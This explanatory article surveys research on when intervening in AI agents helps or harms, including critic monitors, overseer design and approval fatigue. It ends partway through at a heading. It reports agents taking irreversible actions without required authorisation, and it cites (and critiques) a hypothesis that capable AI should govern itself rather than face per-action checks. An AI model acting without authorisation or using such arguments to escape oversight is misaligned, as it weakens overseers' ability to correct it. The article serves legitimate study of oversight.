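# When frequent human intervention makes oversight of AI systems worse

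## What counts as an intervention and how more of them can do harm

Human oversight of AI agents means watching software that acts on someone's behalf and correcting it when it goes wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the company's Claude models, defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages to other agents. Supervisors can approve, correct, redirect or stop agents. More frequent intervention often makes the outcome safer, but a correction can also damage work that was going well, and under some conditions a supervisor who steps in more gets worse results than one who steps in less.

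Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to move a program from one database library to another. Half an hour later, the agent has rewritten a dozen files, tests that passed that morning are failing, and the agent has started to edit a configuration file she did not expect it to touch. A migration like this usually breaks a program before getting it working again, so the failing tests are weak evidence of trouble. But the agent may have misread the request, in which case every further minute adds to what she will have to undo. She can wait, read the changes, ask a question or stop the run. If she stops it and the plan was sound, she is left with a half-migrated program and an agent that must resume from her message that something is wrong.

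### Checking, asking and stepping in

The developer is the *overseer*, the person or automated monitor that watches an agent and can change what it does. If she only reads the changed files, she is *checking*. An *intervention* is any act that changes the agent's course, whether a block, a correction, a rollback to an earlier state, a takeover or a stop. An intervention is an *override* if she replaces the agent's decision with her own, for example by choosing the configuration setting herself. Herrmann (2025), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, uses "intervention" more narrowly, for a temporary change after which the automated process resumes, as when a driver halts a self-parking car until some children have passed. He excludes emergency shutdown and permanent reconfiguration. He also holds that intervention should be the exception,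 and that a system that routinely needs it should be replaced or reconfigured.

An *alarm* is an automatic signal that asks the overseer to look or act, and it is false when nothing needed correcting. Herrmann's example is a maintenance system that treats pressure fluctuations in a pump as a sign of coming failure. Such systems often raise false alarms when they are new, and a plant that obeyed them all would pay for many unnecessary repairs. An *approval prompt* is a request that a person allow or refuse one proposed action before the agent takes it. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 203 developers, describes the typical case, in which the agent stops midway through a task to ask permission to run a command or change the code. Refusing is an intervention. Approving leaves the agent's course unchanged, so it counts as checking, although it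 still interrupts the work and takes some attention. A developer who answers two hundred prompts in a day and refuses two of them has therefore intervened twice.

The *intervention threshold* is the level of estimated risk or deviation at which the overseer acts. For an automated monitor, it can be an explicit number. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) built a critic, a small language model that predicts whether an agent is about to fail, and had it intervene whenever the predicted probability of failure was above 0.6. The developer with the half-finished migration also has a threshold, though she would probably struggle to state it.

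Oversight also differs in timing. *The Oversight Fallacy*, a primer by Passi and Singh for the research institute Data & Society, distinguishes steering, real-time monitoring and post-hoc auditing. Steering comes before the run, when the developer limits which folders the agent can reach, sets a budget or revises its plan. Monitoring happens while the agent works, and auditing reconstructs afterwards what it did. Approval before an action involves both steering and monitoring, because the developer decides in advance that the agent must ask before deleting files, then answers the request during the run.

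Live intervention is not always the right tool. In a computational biology laboratory that Passi and Singh observed, researchers asked an agent to compare how a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The agent skipped the step of averaging each fly separately and used one fly to represent the whole group. By luck, that fly's speeds were close to the group's average, so the answer fell within tolerance and passed. The team found the fault only when it reviewed how the agent had reached the answer. A pause button is of little use to someone who cannot tell what the agent has done, and Passi and Singh complain that the makers of agents emphasise intervention, and to some extent control, over knowledge and observation.

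People combine these forms of oversight in different ways. In the *Let the Agent Do It?* survey (2026), 30.8% of software practitioners said they review an agent's changes step by step, while 40.2% said they let it run with little active monitoring. The mix also changes with experience. New users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, let it run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. Yet the experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Because they skip approvals more often but also interrupt more, neither "more oversight" nor "less oversight" describes them well.

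### The four outcomes

Whether an intervention helped depends on what the agent would have done without it, which nobody observes directly. Vasudev and colleagues made the comparison by running the same tasks twice, with and without their critic, and sorting the results into four cells.

| | Task succeeds with intervention | Task fails with intervention |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent alone would have succeeded** | Success either way | Disruption |
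| **Agent alone would have failed** | Recovery | Failure either way |

An intervention changes the number of successes only if it rescues a task that would have failed or spoils one that would have succeeded. Suppose an agent would finish 80 of 100 tasks unaided, and an overseer rescues half of the 20 failures but spoils 15% of the 80 successes. She gains ten tasks and loses twelve, a net loss of two, because there were four times as many successes to spoil as failures to rescue. For any given rates of rescuing and spoiling tasks, there is a break-even failure rate below which intervening at those rates does net harm.

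The developer who stops the migration sees whether the task succeeded after she stepped in, so she learns which column she is in but not which row.

### Three routes to harm

An intervention can spoil good work. Vasudev and colleagues built a critic to predict which of an agent's runs would fail. It scored 0.94 on the usual measure of accuracy, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect discrimination. When it predicted failure, it either undid the agent's last action and let the agent retry, or left the action alone and added a warning that failure was likely. It could intervene at most three times per task. When the model MiniMax-M2.1 answered questions that require several steps of research, even the least harmful version of the intervention lowered its success rate from 64% to 38.5%. With GLM-4.7, the same critic lowered success on the same questions by between zero and about four percentage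 points. The critic's accuracy cannot explain such a large difference between the models. Vasudev and colleagues attribute it to how each agent absorbs a correction, since some agents drop an undone step with little side effect and others lose a line of reasoning that had been correct.

Repeated interventions can also do harm when a new one comes before the last has taken full effect. An agent needs some steps after a correction before anyone can tell whether it worked, and a second correction during those steps disturbs a situation that is still changing. Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Last Doubt*, trained a controller that could make an agent ask the user, search for information, take a reversible action or take an irreversible one. Each training example recorded what happened after the controller forced one of these choices and then left the agent alone, so the controller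 learned the value of isolated interventions. When Liu and colleagues let it act throughout each task, it overrode the agent at 93% of decision points and lowered the overall score on ToolSandbox, a simulated test of tool use, by 0.07. They then made it hand back control for good once it had proposed the same kind of action three times in a row. The intervention rate fell to 23%, and the score rose to 0.03 above that of the agent working alone.

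They also varied how many repetitions the controller needed before it stopped intervening. On unfamiliar kinds of task, a limit of two gave a gain of 0.036, three gave 0.023, four gave 0.004 and five gave a small loss, while the intervention rate rose from about 10% to 42%. This is the clearest evidence so far that frequency itself matters, because the controller was otherwise the same in every run. Frequent interventions may keep the agent from settling, but the results also fit a simpler explanation, in which every override carries a small chance of damage and the chances add up. The agents were small open models tested on a single benchmark. The restrained controller improved task completion but reduced safety, since it led to more critical errors (irreversible actions without the required authorisation) than the agent made alone.

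The remaining way to do harm is to use up the overseer's attention. Prompts and checks can do this even when she never intervenes, and she may then miss the one action she needed to stop. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a guard program that refers five actions a day to a human reviewer with one that refers five hundred. By the three-hundredth routine approval, the reviewer is clicking through without scrutiny, a decline known as approval fatigue, and approves a malicious action late in the queue like any other. This comparison comes from modelling, without human subjects. Wu and colleagues surveyed developers and found that scrutiny was uneven. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without a close look. The survey cannot establish whether the volume of prompts was the cause. But approving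 actions takes a lot of attention because, according to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), the approver must judge each decision as an expert in the task while keeping in mind the agent's plan, current state and earlier actions.

Ramirez and Plajutin (2026), in *The Intervention Penalty*, state the general hypothesis most directly. They propose that frequent human checkpoints impose a measurable penalty on AI agents, much as micromanagement does on human workers, and that in software development, structured self-governance is better than oversight of each action if the AI is capable enough. In their simulation, the frequency of intervention may predict a decline in task performance better than the remaining differences in capability do. But they hypothesised the penalty and expressed it mathematically before simulating it, so the simulation can show only what would follow if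 agents incurred such a penalty, including how it might compare with differences in capability. It is not evidence that real agents incur it, and a model in which checkpoints mostly caught errors could just as easily favour frequent ones. The argument also depends heavily on whether the AI is capable enough to be left alone, which is usually what the overseer is trying to find out.

### Frequency, quality and timing

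The number of interventions doesn't show whether they were good or well timed. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) separately measures several aspects of how people share a web task with an agent: how often the person intervenes relative to the total number of actions, how many steps the person takes for each of the agent's, how far into the task the person's steps occur, and whether control returns to the agent afterwards. Two users who intervene equally often can differ on all the other measures. For example, one might fix a wrong date early and return control to the agent, while the other takes over near the end and finishes the task alone.

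People can check an AI system's work often and still miss its defects. The 36 participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) kept testing the agent's code and reviewing its results, but their checks could not reveal silent defects. Their confidence hardly varied between tasks, although their success at finding defects varied a great deal. More checks of the same kind would presumably have missed the defects too. Interventions can also be badly timed, and automation does not obviously solve this. Modgil (2026), in *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing*, argues that triggers based on affect and language models acting as judges both fail to time interventions on autonomous agents. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends measuring detection, the quality of interventions, the time and mental load they take, and how well the work recovers, rather than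 just noting that an approval step exists, as many evaluations do.

### Why a raw correlation proves little

Overseers step in when things are already going badly. The tasks with the most interventions will therefore tend to have the worst results, even if every intervention helped. Statisticians call this confounding, because a third factor, here the difficulty of the task or the trouble the agent is already in, affects both the number of interventions and the result.

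Interventions and failures often occur together in records of real coding sessions, partly because of how failure is measured. Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-chat*, read the 50 sessions with the lowest success ratings in their collection. Among the most common failures were sessions that the user had ended by interrupting the agent before it could deliver anything useful. The interruption contributed to the low rating in these sessions, so the two correlate almost automatically. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, searched 20,574 sessions for breakdowns between developer and agent. They counted a breakdown only when the developer objected to something, so all 16,118 of their episodes contain pushback. Only about 9% of the episodes reached a visible resolution, and 91% of those needed an explicit correction from the user. This is some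 reason to think the corrections were necessary, but the logs don't show how many of the problems the agent would have fixed by itself.

Trends over time are misleading in the same way. Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. The simpler explanation is that a better agent needs less help, not that leaving the agent alone improved its results. The bias can run in the opposite direction when people supervise easy work more closely. On Anthropic's API, some form of human involvement accompanies 87% of actions in the simplest tasks and 67% in complex ones. Someone who carelessly compared the two groups of tasks would credit the humans with results that came from the tasks being easy.

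Randomisation separates the effect of intervening from the trouble that prompts it, because chance decides which sessions get the intervention. *Wink* (2026) reports a randomised live trial of an automatic system that stepped in when a coding agent misbehaved. The agent's tool calls failed 5.07% of the time with the system and 5.29% without it, and engineers had to intervene 4.2% less often per session. These effects are small but favour intervening, and random assignment makes it possible to attribute them to the system, which is not possible from the session logs.

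The alternative is to replay the same decision point with different actions. Liu and colleagues copied the complete state of the test environment at 1,036 decision points, forced each permitted kind of action from the same starting point and let the agent finish, which gave them 3,115 outcomes. Because the branches share a starting point, difficulty cannot confound the comparison, but chance still can. When Liu and colleagues repeated the procedure three times, the best action changed at 345 of the 725 decision points that the runs had in common. The two-by-two table has the same weakness. An agent that runs the same task twice with no overseer will sometimes succeed once and fail once, and such tasks will be miscounted as recoveries or disruptions. These errors should roughly cancel in the net effect, but they inflate both rates, and the only way to measure by how much is to run the unassisted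 agent repeatedly.

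## When stepping in helps more than it disrupts

The four outcomes of an intervention lead to a short formula for its effect. An agent's *baseline failure rate*, p, is the share of tasks it would fail if left alone. The *recovery rate*, r, is the share of those failures that intervention turns into successes, and the *disruption rate*, d, is the share of would-be successes that it turns into failures. Of all tasks, a share p·r moves from failure to success and a share (1 − p)·d moves the other way. Vasudev and colleagues write the effect as the difference between the two:

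change in success rate = p·r − (1 − p)·d

The terms cancel when p·r = (1 − p)·d. Collecting everything that contains p gives p·(r + d) = d, so the *break-even failure rate* is

p* = d / (r + d)

Intervention raises an agent's success rate if the agent fails more often than the threshold p*, and lowers it if the agent fails less often.

If an overseer rescues 60% of failures and spoils 10% of successes, the break-even failure rate p* is 0.1/0.7, or about 14%. With an agent that fails 30% of the time, rescues add 18 percentage points to the success rate and disruptions subtract 7, so it rises by 11 points. The same overseer lowers the success rate by 3 points when the agent fails only 10% of the time, because rescues add 6 points and disruptions subtract 9.

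A fixed policy can therefore become harmful as agents improve, and the people running it may not notice. Suppose a team adopts this overseer when its agent fails 30% of the time and keeps her through several upgrades, until the agent fails only 10%. The team sees success with the overseer rise from 81% to 87%. The new agent would have reached 90% alone, but the team can't see that from results that all include the overseer.

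The example holds r and d fixed, which real upgrades may not do. A better agent might recover from a mistaken correction, which would lower d, or its remaining failures might be ones the overseer cannot fix, which would lower r. The formula also counts all failures alike, so a team that cares about severity has to weight them. An overseer who acts only on signs of trouble will also intervene less often when an agent shows fewer of them. With perfect detection, she would never intervene in a good run, so d and p* would both be zero. Better detection should therefore make intervention safer, and Vasudev and colleagues tested by how much.

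### An accurate critic that made agents worse

Their critic, which either undid an agent's last action or added a warning, had an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.94. AUROC is the share of pairs, each with one failure and one success, in which the predictor gives the failure the higher risk score (Shi and Assunção, 2026, *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?*), so the critic ordered about 94 of every 100 such pairs correctly. Because AUROC measures only ranking, it doesn't show how many good runs score above the threshold for acting, or what happens to them once the critic acts.

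Vasudev and colleagues tested the critic on three benchmarks: HotPotQA (100 questions that require combining several facts), GAIA (30 tasks for a general assistant with web access and other tools) and ALFWorld (202 household chores in a text simulation). They tried four versions of the intervention on each agent: the rollback and the warning, each with and without a correction for the critic's overconfidence.

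| Benchmark | Agent | Success alone | Best of four versions | Worst of four versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 54.7% | 49.7% |
| HotPotQA | GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 70.3% | 66.7% |
| HotPotQA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 38.5% | 34.7% |
| GAIA | Qwen-3-8B | 18.9% | 14.5% | 8.9% |
| GAIA | GLM-4.7 | 34.4% | 31.1% | 23.3% |
| GAIA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7% | 16.7% | 12.2% |
| ALFWorld | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8% | 8.6% | 6.9% |
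| ALFWorld | GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | 15.8% | 13.4% |
| ALFWorld | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1% | 16.6% | 15.3% |

No version helped any agent on HotPotQA or GAIA. MiniMax-M2.1 fared even worse on GAIA than on HotPotQA, losing at least 30 points with every version. The only clear gain was on ALFWorld, where Qwen-3-8B rose by 2.8 points. Vasudev and colleagues treat this as evidence of an improvement but not of its precise size, because the gain is near the limit of what their sample could detect.

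A high failure rate did not guarantee that intervention would help. Qwen-3-8B fails 81% of GAIA tasks on its own, and every version of the intervention still lowered its score, although a test with 30 tasks can reliably detect only effects of about 12 points or more. Intervention helps only when the failure rate p exceeds the threshold p*, which can be roughly estimated for HotPotQA from the published figures. Vasudev and colleagues calculated what each agent would have scored if the critic had rolled back actions only in runs that were going to fail. This removes all disruption, so the remaining gain is p·r, and the difference between this score and the actual one is (1 − p)·d.

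| Agent on HotPotQA | r | d | p* | Actual failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 18% | 18% | 49% | 43% |
| GLM-4.7 | 16% | 9% | 36% | 30% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 11% | 46% | 81% | 36% |

All three agents fail less often than their break-even rate. The recovery rates are also low. With perfect foresight, the critic would have raised success by only four to eight points. Running the agent twice and always keeping the better answer would have raised it by seven to eleven, so a fresh, unassisted attempt rescued more failures than a rollback did. That comparison assumes someone can tell which answer is better, but in a preliminary test, a language model that judged the answers alone did no better than chance.

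The disruptions happened early, and in every one that Vasudev and colleagues traced, the agent would otherwise have succeeded within its first two steps. When Qwen-3-8B was asked which star of the sitcom *Roseanne* is in *Scream 2*, it had the right name immediately. Then the critic intervened, and the agent started searching. The search triggered another intervention, and the agent ran out of steps without answering. MiniMax-M2.1 left 3.3% of the HotPotQA questions unanswered when working alone and 46.1% when the critic was active.

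Forbidding early interventions reduced the damage to Qwen-3-8B on HotPotQA but did not remove it. On ALFWorld, the same rule removed the gain from intervening. Late warnings left the agent at its unassisted score of 5.8%, and late rollbacks lowered it to 4.3%. None of six critic thresholds between 0.4 and 0.9 brought Qwen-3-8B back to its unassisted score on HotPotQA, and a critic with 23 times as many parameters was slightly worse at predicting failure. When a tailored explanation replaced the generic warning, Qwen-3-8B recovered some of its loss, but MiniMax-M2.1 fell further, from 36.7% to 24.7%.

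### How much a 50-task pilot can show

Vasudev and colleagues recommend measuring p, r and d before deploying an intervention, by running 50 to 100 tasks with and without it, and deploying it only if p exceeds p* by a safety margin. In their own pilot, Qwen-3-8B failed about 89% of 50 ALFWorld tasks (p), with r at about 12% and d at about 56%. That put p* at about 82%, below p, so they predicted a gain, and the full run of 202 tasks showed one.

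The estimate of d is based on very few successes. An agent that succeeds 10.7% of the time completes about five tasks in 50, and d is the share of those five that the intervention disrupts. If it disrupted three, the estimate would be 60%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 15% to 95%. Repeating the tasks narrows the interval somewhat. The published percentages are consistent with three runs of each task, in which the intervention disrupted 9 of 16 successes and recovered 16 of 134 failures. Even if all 150 runs were independent, which repeats of the same task are not, the interval for d would be about 30% to 80%.

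With r at 12%, that range puts p* between 71% and 87%, still below the failure rate of 89%. But r is uncertain too, and if it were 7%, near the bottom of its interval, p* would be 89% and the predicted gain would vanish. A simpler check is to count the runs whose result changed. Sixteen improved and nine got worse. If the intervention made no difference, a split at least that favourable would occur about 11% of the time. The pilot gave the right answer, but on weak evidence. Its tasks were also unrepresentative, since the agent's unassisted success rate was 10.7% on them and 5.8% on the full set.

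A poor estimate of d matters less when few tasks succeed, because the formula multiplies d by 1 − p. Here an error of 25 points in d would shift the predicted change in success by 2.7 points, still more than half of the 4.7-point gain the pilot predicted. With reliable agents, r is hard to estimate instead, because fifty tasks from an agent that fails 10% of the time contain only about five failures.

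Pilots of this size are much better at detecting interventions that do serious harm. At the HotPotQA rates estimated above for MiniMax-M2.1, 50 tasks would produce about 15 disruptions and two recoveries, a difference too large to attribute to chance. This fits the use Vasudev and colleagues stress most, identifying when not to intervene. They also warn that estimates from one kind of task probably won't carry over to another. The same caution should apply to a new version of the agent.

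### Why failure risk is the wrong trigger

The break-even rate shows whether a policy helps on average, but it doesn't show when to act. Many automated overseers act when the estimated risk of failure crosses a threshold. But a high risk justifies stepping in only if doing so would lower it.

Whether stepping in helps depends on the *intervention advantage*, which is the expected result of intervening at a given moment minus the expected result of letting the agent continue. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*, write it as Q_i(h) − Q_continue(h), where h is everything the agent has done and observed so far and Q is the expected result of an action, including its costs. When only success counts, the advantage is again p·r − (1 − p)·d, with all three rates specific to that moment. A risk score estimates only p. In an example from the paper, two runs both have a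 risk score of 0.82, but handing the work to a stronger model would save one of them, while nothing would save the other.

Risk scores may even flag the failures that a retry is least likely to fix. Shi and Assunção imagine an agent that solves 90% of easy issues and 10% of hard ones, with equal numbers of each. Nine in ten failures then occur on hard issues, where a second attempt works only 10% of the time. The rest are bad runs on easy issues, where a second attempt works 90% of the time. A score that recognises hard issues would have an excellent AUROC, but it would raise alarms where a retry rarely works and miss the failures that a retry would usually fix.

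Real predictors look much like this. Shi and Assunção studied seven models on 500 software issues. A score based only on how often other models failed an issue predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.92. Predictors that read the run reached about 0.62, and added nothing measurable once difficulty and the model's identity were known. Vasudev and colleagues' figure of 0.94 also pools different tasks, so part of it may reflect which questions are hard. Acting on such predictions can save money while rescuing few tasks. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) reports that a system that restarts unpromising coding runs cut token use by 14.6% to 20.4%. Shi and Assunção note that its restarts added only 0.2 points to success.

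An error that has already happened is also a poor trigger for intervention. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined 1,403 errors that agents made on desktop and web tasks, and found that the agents corrected 725 of them without help, often within a few steps. An overseer who stepped in at every error would have done so unnecessarily about half the time, although an agent that corrects an error may still fail the task. The share of errors corrected ranged from 33% on the web tasks to 66% for the best agent on the desktop tasks.

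### Training an overseer on the right quantity

To measure the advantage directly, Zhang and colleagues branched ALFWorld runs at chosen moments, much as Liu and colleagues did in ToolSandbox. In one branch the agent continued, in another the simulation's built-in expert planner took over, and in a third the run quit. Success scored 1 and failure −1, minus small penalties for a handoff and for each step, while quitting scored 0. They rated each overseer by its *regret*, meaning how far, on average, the result of its chosen action fell short of the result of the best available action.

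Zhang and colleagues then trained several versions of an automated overseer, using the same 26 features of the run, type of model and procedure for setting thresholds, and varied only what each version learned to predict. The version that predicted failure had a regret of 0.51, while the one that predicted the result of intervening had a regret of 0.09. Predicting the advantage of intervening over continuing was a little worse, at 0.15, because a single difference cannot show when both options are bad and quitting is best. An overseer that estimated the value of continuing and the value of intervening separately did best, at 0.07.

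Calibrating the failure score better didn't help. A score is *calibrated* if, say, 70% of the runs it rates at 70% risk fail. Zhang and colleagues recalibrated the agent's confidence score and cut its calibration error from 0.463 to 0.006, but regret stayed at 0.318. Recalibration changed the scores but not the order of the runs, so a threshold on the new scores could only select sets of runs that some threshold on the old scores could already select. The order was the problem because it mixed moments when intervening was best with moments when quitting was best all along the scale. Among moments with a learned failure score above 0.7, intervening was best in 46% and quitting in 48%.

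They also ran the overseers live on 300 new tasks, with GPT-5.4 taking over any task that was handed off. The overseer that acted on failure risk handed off 48% of tasks and succeeded on 37% of all tasks. The one trained on the results of intervening handed off 35% and succeeded on 45%. The small agents alone succeeded on 24%, and handing off every task gave a success rate of 40%. Selective handoff probably beat constant handoff because the small agents finished some tasks that GPT-5.4 would have failed, though the difference between 40% and 45% is only 15 tasks.

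These results favour well-chosen interventions, which need not be rare. In a second set of ALFWorld runs, with branches spread across the whole episode, calling the expert was the best choice at 78% of the moments, because the expert was very good and the agents were weak. An overseer that called the expert every time had a regret of 0.263, slightly lower than the 0.286 of the overseer that acted on failure risk, though a controller trained on the branches reached 0.088. When interventions achieved little, such as asking the same model to check its answer to a maths problem, the choice of trigger made little difference. It is also somewhat unclear where the gain in the live result came from. After costs, the better overseer scored only 0.03 above a policy of quitting every task at the first decision, and Zhang and colleagues did not separate the benefit of better handoffs from that of knowing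 when to give up.

### How often or how well

To test the effect of frequency alone, Vasudev and colleagues rolled back Qwen-3-8B's actions on HotPotQA at random. Success fell from 57.0% with no interventions to 48.3% when they intervened at 20% of steps and 41.7% at 50%. In a comparison at matched rates, success was 51.0% with the critic's rollbacks and 49.0% with random ones. Most of the harm therefore came from rolling back, and the critic's judgement offset only a little of it.

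Liu and colleagues, whose controller SURE-Act improved an agent's score only after they added a rule for handing back control, found the same pattern when they compared nine decision rules on the same pool of tasks. The correlation between intervention rate and score was −0.77. They caution that this does not establish frequency as the only explanation. The rules also differed in what they made the agent do. Two rules adapted from other systems intervened at every decision point, mostly to question the user, and scored about 0.15 below SURE-Act. Part of the correlation may therefore reflect the quality of the interventions as well as their frequency.

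Liu and colleagues also tested how much of SURE-Act's benefit came from its learned choices and how much from intervening infrequently. They compared it with a fixed schedule that intervened about as often, at 23% of decision points, but always forced the same kind of action. SURE-Act raised the score by 0.028 and the schedule by 0.008. The interval for the difference includes zero, so the experiment could not show that the learned choices improved the score beyond the effect of the low intervention rate.

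Liu and colleagues expected a less capable agent to gain less, but on unfamiliar tasks the smallest model gained the most, 0.058 against 0.022 and 0.025 for two larger ones. This fits the break-even formula, since an agent that fails more often gives an overseer more failures to correct and fewer successes to spoil. The evidence is weak, though, because when the researchers allowed for differences between families of tasks, the intervals for the smallest and middle-sized models included zero.

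Deployment records are harder to interpret. *Wink*, a study of a live system that corrects misbehaving coding agents, counts a recovery when the agent does not repeat the misbehaviour. The recovery rate was 91% in conversations with one intervention and 79% in those with several. *Wink* suggests that the second rate was lower because the tasks were harder, but the gap could also mean that repeated interventions work less well.

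Frequent intervention can also work. In *Learning When and How to Intervene*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) built HiSentinel, a small model that reads each action a coding agent proposes before the action runs. It can allow the action, send it back with advice, or pause to ask a person for missing information. HiSentinel was trained on the judgements of a larger model that saw how each recorded run turned out, but it has to make its own decisions without knowing the outcome. The training labels marked an action for intervention only if stepping in seemed likely to help finish the task. Human reviewers rejected a quarter of the 2,252 proposed interventions they checked in the data, often because the agent could recover or was already fixing the problem.

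On 50 software tasks, HiSentinel intervened 242 times, nearly five times per task, and the number of tasks solved rose from 15 to 22. With SWE-PRM, which gives feedback every five steps, there were 284 interventions and the number solved fell from 15 to 10. Zhao and colleagues judged 45% of HiSentinel's interventions beneficial, 11% harmful and the rest neutral. They judged only three of SWE-PRM's 284 beneficial, or 1.1%. They based these labels on what was known at the time of each intervention, not on its measured effect, but the task results agree with them. HiSentinel rescued eight of 35 failures (r = 23%) and spoiled one of 15 successes (d = 7%), so p*, the failure rate above which intervening helps, was about 23%. SWE-PRM rescued one failure and spoiled six successes, which puts its p* at about 93%. The agent failed 70% of the tasks alone, which is well above HiSentinel's p* but well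 below SWE-PRM's, although the two intervened at similar rates.

The same figures can be used to predict how much HiSentinel would help a stronger agent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed 40% of these tasks alone, so if r and d stayed the same, HiSentinel should have raised its success rate by about five points. The rate rose by six, from 60% to 66%, which is three more tasks. The close match is partly luck, because d is based on a single spoiled task. These estimates put the break-even failure rate, p*, at about a fifth, so an agent that failed less often than that would do better without HiSentinel. With two spoiled tasks, p* would have been 37%, close to Sonnet's own failure rate.

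Zhao and colleagues also found that stepping in less often can lower performance. Two variants of HiSentinel raised fewer false alarms but missed more of the interventions that were needed, and they solved 34% and 36% of the tasks, against 44% for the full version. They argue that an agent can sometimes recognise a mistaken objection and carry on, whereas a flawed action that nobody stops goes ahead. MiniMax-M2.1, by contrast, could be derailed by one mistaken objection. These differences are small in absolute terms. A change to how HiSentinel stored its earlier computations lowered the number of tasks solved from 22 to 18, even though it altered few decisions in a matched check.

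### What a human overseer would change

The main objection to applying these findings to human oversight is that the overseers were AI models, and a person knows and notices different things from a critic model. A less serious objection is that many of the agents were small. The ones that Zhang and colleagues used had seven or eight billion parameters, and those that Liu and colleagues used had between four and fourteen billion. But small size can't fully explain the results, since MiniMax-M2.1 is a large model and had the worst losses.

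A human overseer doesn't affect p, which describes what the agent does without her, but she changes r and d. Her most obvious effect is on r, since she may know things that neither the agent nor an automated critic can find out, such as what the user wanted. *Ask or Assume*, a benchmark that hides essential details of the task, gives some idea of how much this knowledge helps. One agent's success rate rose from 23% to 33% when HiSentinel could pause it and ask a simulated user a question. In *Atria Dawn* (2026), people recalled the most serious difficulty in each of 588 tasks they had done with agents. Human intervention got the work moving again in 76% of cases, and the agent recovered alone in 23%. People mostly helped by adding context or diagnosing the problem, and took over the work in only 0.7% of cases. These figures probably overstate r, because they come from people's memories of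 difficulties they had noticed.

People can't rescue a failure they don't notice. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* missed silent defects in an agent's code even while testing it, and some produced relevant evidence but misread it. Human judgement might therefore raise r a lot when the problem is visible or the agent lacks information, and hardly at all when the output looks right but isn't.

It is less clear whether people disrupt less than critics do. *Q-OIL* (2026) comes close to measuring the human intervention advantage. Eight people experienced in controlling robots remotely watched simulated robots learn three tasks and stepped in when progress looked poor. Judged against a fully trained reference, the person's action was better than the robot's in 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections. The other 30% to 48% were no improvement, even though people chose when to step in. The study is small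 compared with the records of people overriding older decision algorithms, and steering a robot arm is quite unlike redirecting a coding agent.

Part of d also depends on the agent, whoever the overseer is. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) compared web agents on matched tasks with and without a mid-task change of instructions. Even capable agents often carried on with outdated assumptions or gave answers that didn't fit the new goal. The extra instructions still tended to improve success, but unevenly. So even a good correction can do damage if the agent handles it badly, and a more skilled overseer can't fully remove that risk.

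When an agent is likely to fail and the overseer can help, waiting too long to step in makes success less likely. In *Requesting Expert Reasoning* (2026), an agent playing Minecraft asked a human expert for help after a set number of failed attempts. On an easy task, crafting a wooden sword, it succeeded every time with a limit of up to five failures. On a harder one, crafting a stone pickaxe, success dropped sharply once the limit exceeded three. Raising the limit from one to three on the harder task had already cut the human's share of the work from nearly 30% to 10%.

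## What happens when people override machine decisions

Few experiments show how well people choose when to correct an AI agent, but researchers have long studied people who override older systems, such as programs that forecast demand, set prices or estimate risk. These programs make definite recommendations, so researchers can compare each one with the person's decision and sometimes work out what each would have led to.

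### When companies ignored the overrides

An American retailer of replacement car parts used a planning tool that flagged poorly selling products for removal from its stores. The company's buyers could override the tool and keep a product, and they did so for 71.24% of its recommendations, according to *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, 2022). To test whether the overrides helped, the retailer followed them in some stores and ignored them in a random selection of others. The trial ran for 12 months and covered more than 30,000 products, according to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021). *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) reports that the overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%.

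All of the loss came from established products. Overrides raised profitability by more than 23% on parts new to the market, but most of the catalogue was mature or declining products. George Mason University, where Kushwaha is a professor, attributes the gain to information that the tool lacked. A new part has no sales history to forecast from. While a car is under warranty, dealers replace its parts and buy them directly from the manufacturers. The manufacturers therefore learn early how a new part is selling, and the buyers hear about it from their contacts there. In terms of the break-even formula, the tool probably failed more often on new parts (a higher p), and the buyers could correct more of its failures (a higher r).

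A company may be able to separate good overrides from bad ones before they take effect. At Zalando, a European online fashion retailer, an algorithm sets a discount for each product in each country, and managers can replace it with a larger one. The managers follow fashion trends that are hard to capture in data, but they set the same discount in every country, while the algorithm can vary it. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments that blocked the overrides on a random selection of products. The first covered only the less promising half of overrides, ranked by how the predicted profit margin at the manager's price compared with the margin at the algorithm's price. Over 15 days, blocking these overrides raised prices by 30%, cut sales by 65% and raised profit by 237%. The percentage increase in profit is so large partly because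 the starting profit was small, since one half of these products was losing money overall at the managers' prices.

The second experiment covered the whole range in eight countries for 13 days. On the products that managers had tried to reprice, blocking the overrides cut revenue by 38% and did not change profit significantly. Huelden and colleagues then split these products by the same prediction. Blocking the more promising overrides reduced profit. Blocking the less promising ones raised it, though the increase could be due to chance. Two weeks may also be too short to judge a discount, because discounts are sometimes meant to clear stock that would otherwise remain unsold.

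### Small corrections and large ones

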